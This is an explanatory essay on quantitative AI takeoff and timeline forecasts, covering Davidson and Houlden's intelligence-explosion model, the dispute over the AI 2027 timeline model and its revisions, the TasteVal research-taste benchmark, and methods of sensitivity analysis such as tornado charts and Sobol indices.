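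Davidson and Houlden also drew r and p independently, even though r is p divided by β. They argue that past data provide direct evidence about r, so a high draw for p should come with a high β. Someone with better evidence about β would instead draw p and β and calculate r from them. High values of p would then tend to come with high values of r, making the fastest explosions more common.

### Are the inputs guesses?

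When Davidson presented the paper on a forum, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs. The reader pointed to the estimate that better learning algorithms could make AI 3 to 30 times as efficient as the human brain, and asked why the upper figure wasn't 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The reader also worried that people would mistake equations and a Monte Carlo simulation for evidence about how large an explosion would be.

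Davidson largely agreed about the estimate. He had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the sizes, and had others review the results. He called this item, a catch-all for improvements nobody had listed, especially ungrounded. He accepted that the true uncertainty about the limits was much wider than his distribution, and that a wider distribution would make dramatic explosions more likely.

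He defended the model itself, which is only four lines of code. Most of the paper is about estimating each input in several ways. He said the simulation helped him better understand what his own guesses implied and let other people test theirs. He also argued that the paper did contain evidence about the size of an explosion, including signs that r might already be below 1.

Another reader noticed that Davidson and Houlden's high-end guesses for improvements beyond human learning multiplied to 14 orders of magnitude, although the paper gave 12 at the time and then cut the figure to 10 to avoid double counting. Davidson re-ran the model with 16 instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points, from a baseline of roughly 15%. The 18% figure is therefore more sensitive to guesses about the limits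 than the 57% figure.

### One range or several?

A single smooth distribution treats the uncertainty about r as a matter of degree, but published estimates differ by field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several of them. The last column below uses a normal distribution for the chess estimate and lognormal distributions for the other two.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval | Chance that r is above 1 |
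|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) | 13% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | about 75% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | about 97% |

Weighting the three fields equally gives a 62% chance, close to Davidson and Houlden's figure. But most of the doubt is now about which field automated AI research will resemble. The language model estimate is the most relevant, though it may be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers' access to computing power grew rapidly over the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from extra hardware. They also give reasons why r could be higher than estimated. For example, the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run.

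The role of computing power creates a larger split. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity to exactly 1 in every run.

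*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion differs in each case. In the table, λ is the part of p that reflects duplicated work, and α is labour's share of the research input. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | With Davidson and Houlden's medians |
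|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ / β is above 1 | met, at 2.4 |
| Exactly 1 | α × λ / β is above 1 | met, at 1.2 |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find | not met |

Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale needed more computing power each year. When Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of such experiments a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour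 and experiments perfect complements.

The data can't show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, which favours substitution, although small-scale results may be a poor guide to the largest models.

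Suppose a forecaster gives the two specifications equal odds. If the inputs are substitutes, r doubles, its range becomes 0.8 to 7.2, and the chance that it exceeds 1 is 90%. If they are complements, a sustained explosion is very unlikely. The overall chance is about 45%, not far from 58%, but finding out which specification is right would move it to 90% or close to zero. Even with complements, three years of progress could still happen in one year, because a burst could come before the shortage of experiments became severe.

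Tadepalli rejects the model's assumption that enough mediocre researchers can do the work of one outstanding researcher, and he separates the share of research tasks AI can perform from its efficiency at those tasks. An explosion then requires two returns to exceed 1, one for capability and one for efficiency. His baseline values are 3.45 and 1.07, so these point estimates imply an explosion. When he drew the inputs from distributions, the capability condition held in 85% of 200,000 draws, the efficiency condition held in 56%, and both held in 49%.

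The ranges lower the capability result because two of them lie mostly below the baseline values. For example, Tadepalli sets how well research tasks can replace one another at 0.61 in his baseline, but draws it uniformly from 0 to 0.83, a range with a median of about 0.42. Mainly for this reason, median capability returns are 2.01 instead of 3.45. He says the 49% is only the share of draws from distributions he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The same caution applies to Davidson and Houlden's 58%.

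### The assumed power law

All these calculations also assume that the growth rate depends on a fixed power of the software level. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what happens without this assumption. Under such a power law, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects this literally, but the equation makes progress look increasingly explosive as the date approaches.

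A distribution over r can't include a different equation, such as one in which software improves at a rate proportional to A × log(A), where A is its level. Growth under that equation is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord suggests this could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learned a little from each other. The case looks negligible to someone who has already assumed a power law and is unsure only of the exponent, but he argues that this conclusion then comes mostly from the assumed form.

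Ord gives more weight to the generation time, the time an improved AI takes to produce its successor. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test each new system. If a generation can never take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit into a year, and growth can't reach infinity however large each improvement is. But if the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall towards zero.

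Davidson and Houlden's retraining version produces almost the same results as the main one, but it lets training runs become ever shorter as progress accelerates. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. If they couldn't be much shorter, a company would train only about one generation of models in four months, and the 41% chance of three years of progress in that time would depend mostly on improvements to existing models. This limit would matter less for the forecast of three years of progress in one year than for the more extreme forecasts.

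### How strong is the feedback now?

Davidson and Houlden's forecast begins after AI has automated all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people are still involved. They describe each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, so the strength of this loop is the product of the two elasticities. They then add the elasticity for the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without additional chips or researchers.

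They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that the feedback sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, while a gain of 15% per point multiplies it by 4.

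The two point estimates put the feedback below the threshold. But if the 9% had a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two, there would be a 23% chance that the feedback is already above it. Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain their data and model are. They also report that the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Feedback that is too weak today is compatible with an r above 1, because r describes research after full automation, when each software improvement expands the entire research workforce.

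## What did the dispute over the AI 2027 timeline model show?

The dispute over the AI 2027 timeline model was mainly about the shape of its growth curve. In up to 45% of simulations, each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. An unlimited number of doublings then fits into a few years, so the forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today or how capable it has to become. Later revisions showed that changing the model's equations could move its median forecast by a year or more, while replacing an input's fixed value with a range moved it by one to three months.

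### Counting doublings

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading AI company would first build a superhuman coder. They define this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast. It must also be efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

The simpler of the two AI 2027 timeline models starts from time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It divides the horizon a superhuman coder would need by the current horizon, converts that ratio into a number of doublings, and multiplies that number by the time each doubling takes. The table gives medians with 80% intervals. Inputs with an interval are lognormal, and a year means 2,000 hours of work.

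| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon, at 80% success | 15 minutes, no range | same |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same |
| Chance that doublings get shorter | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same length | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get longer | 10% | 10% |
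| Change in length at each doubling | 10%, no range | same |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

The simulation also subtracts about a month because companies have better models internally than they release. It shortens the time to the milestone further by assuming that AI speeds up AI research along the way. This speedup applies even to the runs labelled "exponential", so their horizons also grow faster than exponentially.

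Lifland required such a long horizon because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. He thought a six-month horizon on real coding projects would correspond to about ten years on METR's tasks. His median requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, but both got a median arrival date in 2027.

### Why the required horizon hardly matters

Let T be the length of the first doubling and a the fraction by which each one is shorter than the last. The time for n doublings is a geometric series:

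T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T / a. With T at 4.5 months and a at 10%, all future doublings together take 45 months. These figures leave out the speed-up from AI research.

| Horizon reached from 15 minutes | Doublings | Months at a constant pace | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
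| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 131 years | 20 | 90 | 40 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 45 |

The gap between Jurkovic's requirement and Lifland's adds 28 months to the wait if the doubling time stays constant, but less than eight if each doubling is shorter than the last. Lifland's 80% interval for the requirement runs from a month to 1,200 years. That range gives waits of 42 to 104 months with a constant doubling time. With shrinking doubling times, the waits are only 28 to 41 months, so a distribution spanning four orders of magnitude adds little to the spread of dates in these runs.

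The inputs that do matter are T and a. Doubling T doubles every figure in the last column. For Lifland's 16.3 doublings, the wait is 51 months if a is 5% and 28 months if a is 15%. The original model gave T an 80% interval but used 10% for a in every run.

### A 15-nanosecond horizon

Under the same formula, the starting horizon has little effect on the forecast. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds 36 doublings. These would take another 13 years at a constant pace, but they add about eight months to Lifland's central case because each doubling takes less time than the last. In the altered simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

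Peter Johnson, a reader who had examined the code, argued from tests like this that the forecast was almost completely insensitive to what AI can currently do. Lifland replied that medians from 2027 to 2035 were very different results. Both descriptions fit the output. Shrinking doublings applied to at most 45% of runs, which was enough to determine the early dates but not enough to determine the median by themselves. If they had applied to well over half of the runs, the median would also have barely moved.

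Lifland later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. It produced a substantial chance of superhuman coders within a couple of years even if AI could initially do only tasks lasting nanoseconds. He said that the 45% chance of shrinking doublings was a judgement about AI with a 15-minute horizon, and that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower that chance. The two inputs are linked, but the code treated them as independent. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the code than against Lifland's forecast for 2025, when the horizon was about 15 minutes.

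### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal objected that the model included no uncertainty in the starting horizon or the 10%, and that little evidence supported a curve that always reaches infinity.

Lifland and Jurkovic's main conceptual argument was that long tasks resemble each other more than short ones do. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month project. If each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before, AI takes about 1.6 times as long to progress from one-day to two-day tasks as from one-month to two-month tasks. titotal doubted the argument even for people, because an amateur with tutorials might finish a week-long job, while a year-long job needs years of experience. Long tasks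 may be even harder for AI, because it has fewer examples of them to learn from.

AI 2027's main empirical argument for shrinking doubling times was that time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019. titotal replied that the recent acceleration could also reflect a switch to a faster constant pace, or a temporary boost from a new training method. Johnson added that AI assistance might already explain the acceleration. The model included AI assistance separately, so in that case, also using the acceleration to justify shrinking doubling times would count the same evidence twice.

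titotal also ran the formula for AI assistance backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in this formula. If AI assistance currently multiplied progress by 1.1 and a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5, the value halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug had made their median about nine months too early. The intended formula never gives a multiplier below 1, so it wouldn't have produced the anomaly titotal found.

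Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent typical runs of the model, and dropped an argument that shorter delays before public release made shrinking doublings more likely. They rejected the broader complaint about weak evidence, arguing that a forecast has to include every important factor, even those that forecasters can only estimate by intuition, and that theirs was still the least bad model available. They conceded that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's alternative less plausible. Lifland said that someone confident that doublings don't shrink should give superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a much lower probability, though still above 10%.

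### What the revisions changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. The table shows how many months each change added to his median. He warns that the estimates aren't precise to within a month or two.

| Change | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as software improves | +13 | +8 |
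| Shrinking doublings can start later | +5 | −1 |
| Range for software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Range for the 10% reduction | +1 | +1 |

titotal had called the 10% one of the most influential inputs, yet giving it a range moved the median by only a month. Both findings can be true. Changing the central value has a large effect, but draws above and below an unchanged centre mostly offset each other at the median, as they did for the growth rates in Cotra's forecast.

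The largest change was to the equation relating research speed to software progress. The original model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. In the revised version, each further improvement takes more research effort than the last.

In the revised model, 25% of runs start with shrinking doubling times, and most of the others switch to them once the time horizon is long enough. titotal saw no reason to delay the switch. Lifland answered that the conceptual argument for shrinking doubling times is stronger for long tasks, because going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten.

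The revisions moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029. He still gave superhuman coders a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, depending on the model. A reader judging whether the *AI 2027* scenario was plausible could reach much the same conclusion from either version of the forecast.

### Adding up the gaps

The authors also said in their defence that they preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which relies less on the time-horizon curve. This model starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and then adds the time needed to overcome each remaining obstacle. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates. The table gives median gaps in months at the 2024 pace of progress.

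| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

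With these and the forecasters' other inputs, the model gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch expected the shortest delay for longer tasks, the only gap with direct data from METR's trend. FutureSearch's later date comes from other gaps, which all the forecasters had to estimate with much less evidence.

The model samples the gaps with a positive correlation because AI that struggles with one obstacle will probably struggle with others. The correlation widens the range of dates, as in the three-factor example.

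titotal pointed out that the starting date was also a judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would reach the required score between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation used ranges the forecasters had set by hand instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed their judgement, and agreed that the model might be better without the RE-Bench step.

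The forecasters adjusted the model's output for influences outside it to reach their final medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which presents FutureSearch's side of the work, notes that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

### Many curves through the same data

Fitting the curve to data would not have settled the dispute. titotal fitted two curves to the same 11 METR measurements, each with three adjustable parameters. In one, the time horizon took 4.6 months to double at first, and each later doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before. The other accelerated more gently. The curves fit almost equally well, but for 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

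titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, without endorsing any of them. The dates show when each curve reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required.

| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings shrink by 20% each time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's median inputs, with shrinking doublings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
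| The pace since 2024 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Changing the required horizon makes no difference in the first row but a four-year difference in the fifth. An analyst who tested this input using only the first curve would wrongly conclude that it never matters.

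Even someone who assumes a constant doubling time has to choose which data to use. METR (2026) published revised tasks and measurements in January, and the doubling time they give depends on the first year included. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of work, at each doubling time.

| Data from | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours |
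|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | about 660 days |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | about 440 days |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 300 days |

The increase takes 3.4 doublings, so the choice of first year changes the wait by almost exactly a year. In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Starting 20% lower adds about a third of a doubling, or one to two months. Dror Poleg's chart, built from METR's results file, gives later doubling times of 188 days for all the data and 129 days for the data since 2023, so the choice of period still matters far more than the correction.

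Lifland and Jurkovic's range for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months with a median of 4.5, included all three of METR's later estimates. The problem was that their simulation then shortened this doubling time in two separate ways.

People who accept the faster recent pace can still disagree about how long it will last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this pace suggests a median of about three years to AGI, but expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep up that rate once it takes up much of their computing budget. But a METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that software forecasts she had made a month earlier already seemed much too conservative. The pace from 2019 to 2025 had implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours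 by the end of 2026.

New measurements may not settle the question soon. METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 hours at a stricter success rate. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much to create and to test on people. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from the rise towards infinity that would follow if each doubling took less time than the last.

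### The AI Futures Model

The model that replaced this one in December 2025 still uses METR's trend to set the requirement for automated coding, but it ties time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. It has three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it matches the best human researcher in research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, design experiments and learn from them. In the third, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as being far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task.

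With median inputs, and with each doubling taking less time than the last, the old model predicted superhuman coders in January 2027, while the new one predicts them in December 2031. Changes to the equations account for about three years of the five-year difference. About two of those years come from smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated, and one comes from treating computing power for experiments as a separate limit on research. New parameter values account for another year, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff accounts for the last.

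In April 2025, Lifland's overall median was 2030, later than his preferred model's median of December 2028, because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

The shape of the horizon curve still has a large effect. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing shrinking doubling times with a constant one delays automated coding by five years, to 2034. Setting that constant to the recent pace of about four months brings the date back to 2030. Kokotajlo prefers shrinking doubling times on theoretical grounds, because AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. He isn't sure that his other inputs should stay fixed, since a different curve would also change how he interprets a given horizon.

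The later stages depend mainly on whether a "taste-only singularity" occurs, in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last after AI research is fully automated. As with r in Davidson and Houlden's model, this depends on whether gains in ability outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's median inputs they don't, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Progress accelerates in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% it accelerates at least as sharply as in the median case of the old AI 2027 takeoff model.

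That last figure rises to 35% among simulations in which superhuman coders arrive in 2027. Some inputs speed up progress both before and after automation, and the modellers also correlated improvement in coding with improvement in taste. Kokotajlo questions whether early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely. If automation came later, companies would have far more computing power, which might make takeoff faster.

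METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much these details matter. Its model has fewer components, makes deliberately conservative assumptions, and includes neither fully automated coding nor superhuman research taste. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Predicting very capable AI in the 2030s therefore doesn't require the most disputed parts of the AI Futures Model, although both models rely on continued growth in computing power and algorithms.

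The forum discussion of *A simpler AI timelines model* gives the widest estimate of the growth curve's effect, in which changing only the input that determines whether doublings get easier could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. One proposed remedy is to measure directly how much AI speeds up researchers' work instead of inferring it from time horizons. A commenter doubted that this would narrow the range much and thought the simpler model was too confident that 99% automation would come before 2040.

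### Measuring research taste

In October 2026, a new benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), provided data for an input that forecasters had previously set by judgement. It measures how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight AI research problems. Each model could only propose experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the scores. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions.

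Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model a multiplier for how efficiently it used computing power. A model that needs 20 hours on a chip to match a result that took the best expert 40 hours has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier among leading models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

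The AI Futures Model uses the rate of improvement relative to general capability rather than time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that, since December 2025, the multiplier had doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs implied about 8 points per doubling. They put their estimate into the model, kept his other inputs and ran 10,000 simulations.

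| Output | Kokotajlo's inputs | With the TasteVal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The chance of a singularity could change so much because Kokotajlo's inputs put the threshold near the middle of his simulations. Many runs that had just missed the threshold crossed it when the rate of improvement was faster.

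Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations depend on the recent rate continuing and applying to large-scale research inside AI companies, but the benchmark's problems run on a single chip and give quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The benchmark also doesn't test whether AI can choose which problems are worth solving, and none of the submissions they classified contained a genuinely new idea.

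Kokotajlo's original value of 8 points per doubling is within the 95% interval for the rate, which runs from 3.1 to 8.8. The result also depends on the measure used. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores instead of computing time, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

Other limitations could make the benchmark understate AI's ability. A run by the best model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so a larger budget might improve its results. Developers also may not yet be training models specifically for research taste.

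Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their measurement to the feedback model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who had estimated that each index point raises productivity by 9%, less than the 15% needed for self-sustaining progress. That estimate left out research taste. At the TasteVal rate, each point improves experiments by the equivalent of about 15% more experimental computing power. In a fully automated laboratory, this would be enough for self-sustaining progress across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending.

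## How does sensitivity analysis check such a model, and what does it miss?

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or equations to see how much the output changes. It can rank the uncertainties the modeller has written down, so forecasters can see where better evidence would narrow the answer most. It can't establish whether the modeller's ranges were wide enough, and only a test that replaces the equations can show how much the output depends on them.

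### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest sensitivity analysis, the modeller moves one input from the low end of its range to the high end and keeps the others at their central values. Suppose the wait for a milestone is the product of three independent inputs: the units of research still needed, the years each unit takes, and a multiplier for outside delays or help. The inputs are lognormal with medians of 5, 2 and 1, so the central forecast is 10 years. The modeller is 90% sure of the units needed to within a factor of 10, the years per unit to within a factor of 3, and the multiplier to within a factor of 2.

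| Input | 90% range | Wait, with the other two at their medians |
|---|---|---|
| Units of research needed | 0.5 to 50 | 1 to 100 years |
| Years per unit | 0.67 to 6 | 3.3 to 30 years |
| Delay multiplier | 0.5 to 2 | 5 to 20 years |

A tornado chart draws the last column as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, so the bars form the funnel shape that gives the chart its name. The method needs only 21 runs for ten inputs, and readers can easily follow it. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a test of this kind when they put their TasteVal estimate into the AI Futures Model and left Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged.

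The chart ranks these three inputs correctly because the logarithm of the wait is a sum. Doubling the delay multiplier doubles the wait whatever the other inputs are. In many timeline models, an input's effect depends on the other inputs. In the AI 2027 model, for example, the required time horizon hardly mattered if each doubling took less time than the last, but it changed the date by years if the doubling time was constant.

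### Davidson's ranking

Epoch AI, which programmed Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, used the one-at-a-time method to rank the model's inputs. Epoch AI's code for the *Full Takeoff Model* gives each input an aggressive, a best-guess and a conservative value, which correspond to the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of its distribution. The program switches one input between its aggressive and conservative values, keeps the rest at their best guesses, and sorts the inputs by how much the length of takeoff changes. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Because the ranking is based on the length of takeoff, an input could delay AGI by decades and still rank low if it didn't change that length.

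Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, stresses the influence of one input, the effective compute needed to train AGI. If AGI takes less compute to train, takeoff tends to be shorter for two reasons. First, the compute gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them can't be larger than the distance from today's biggest training run to AGI. Second, developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips when they start to cross the gap, so they can cross much of it by buying more chips.

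Takeoff length also depends on the size of the gap, and Davidson considers anything from about 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible. His simplest calculation assumes an average pace of half an order of magnitude a year, so those values give takeoffs of 2 and 16 years. But a gap of 8 is impossible if AGI needs only 3 orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest training run. A one-at-a-time test misses this conflict because it keeps the requirement at a central value that leaves room for any gap in the range. The Monte Carlo simulation excludes the impossible combinations, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

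A simple test can expose a flaw if the output moves in an unexpected direction. A reader who experimented with Davidson's model found that raising the compute needed for full automation could make AI reach 6% automation sooner. In the model, that milestone triggers a surge of investment. The reader looked for the cause in the code and came to doubt the assumed distribution of compute requirements across tasks.

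### The unexplored corners

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations of k inputs fill a cube with k dimensions. The test starts at the centre and moves at most half a unit along one axis, so every point it visits lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

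π^(k/2) / (Γ(k/2 + 1) × 2^k)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

With ten inputs, then, the test leaves 99.75% of the cube unexplored, which Saltelli (2016) likens to "total blindness" about how the model behaves when all its inputs can move. The test actually covers less than the remaining 0.25%, since it samples only a few points along ten lines through the ball. The corners, where every input is extreme, are more than three times as far from the centre as any point the test reaches.

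The argument about combinations of inputs doesn't prove that anything surprising happens in the corners, and for a pure product nothing does. But a modeller usually can't know whether the corners hold surprises without looking, and checking a full grid is slow. Five values for each of ten inputs make almost 10 million combinations, which would take 16 weeks at one second each. Monte Carlo simulation is a practical compromise because every draw changes all the inputs at once and the draws spread through the whole cube.

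### Scenario runs

A scenario run changes several inputs together to represent one coherent future. Epoch AI's code produces nine scenarios for Davidson's model by combining aggressive, best-guess and conservative settings with short, medium and long timelines. Scenarios suit linked inputs because the modeller can choose values that make sense together. Modellers can also use them to answer policy questions, such as what happens if governments restrict chip exports and investment falls as a result.

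Best-case and worst-case runs don't show how likely each future is. In the three-input example, setting every input to the low end of its 90% range gives a wait of two months, and setting every input to the high end gives 600 years. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are at or below their low ends is 1 in 8,000, and the 90% range for the wait is much narrower, from about 0.7 to 141 years. If the inputs always rise and fall together, two months to 600 years is the correct 90% range. A reader needs to know how strongly the inputs are linked before treating these runs as the limits of a forecast.

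### Shares of the variance

Variance-based methods ask how much of the output's spread comes from each input. The usual measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input X is

S = variance of (mean output given X) / total variance of the output

To estimate the first-order index of an input X, a modeller can fix X at one value, draw the other inputs thousands of times and record the average output, then repeat this for many values of X. If the averages differ widely, X explains a lot of the spread in the output. The total index, which also counts X's interactions with other inputs, is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the modeller knew every input except X.

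When a model multiplies independent lognormal inputs, the sensitivity indices for the logarithm of the output can be calculated without simulation. Each input's share of the variance is its squared spread on the log scale divided by the sum of the squared spreads. Factors of 2, 3 and 10 are spreads of 0.30, 0.48 and 1 on a base-10 log scale, so the shares are about 7%, 17% and 76%. The 90% range for the wait runs from one-fourteenth of the median to 14 times the median. The third column below shows how much this range would narrow if the modeller learned one input exactly.

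| Input | Share of log variance | Remaining factor | First-order index, in years | Total index, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of research needed | 76% | 3.7 | 50% | 93% |
| Years per unit | 17% | 11 | 5% | 39% |
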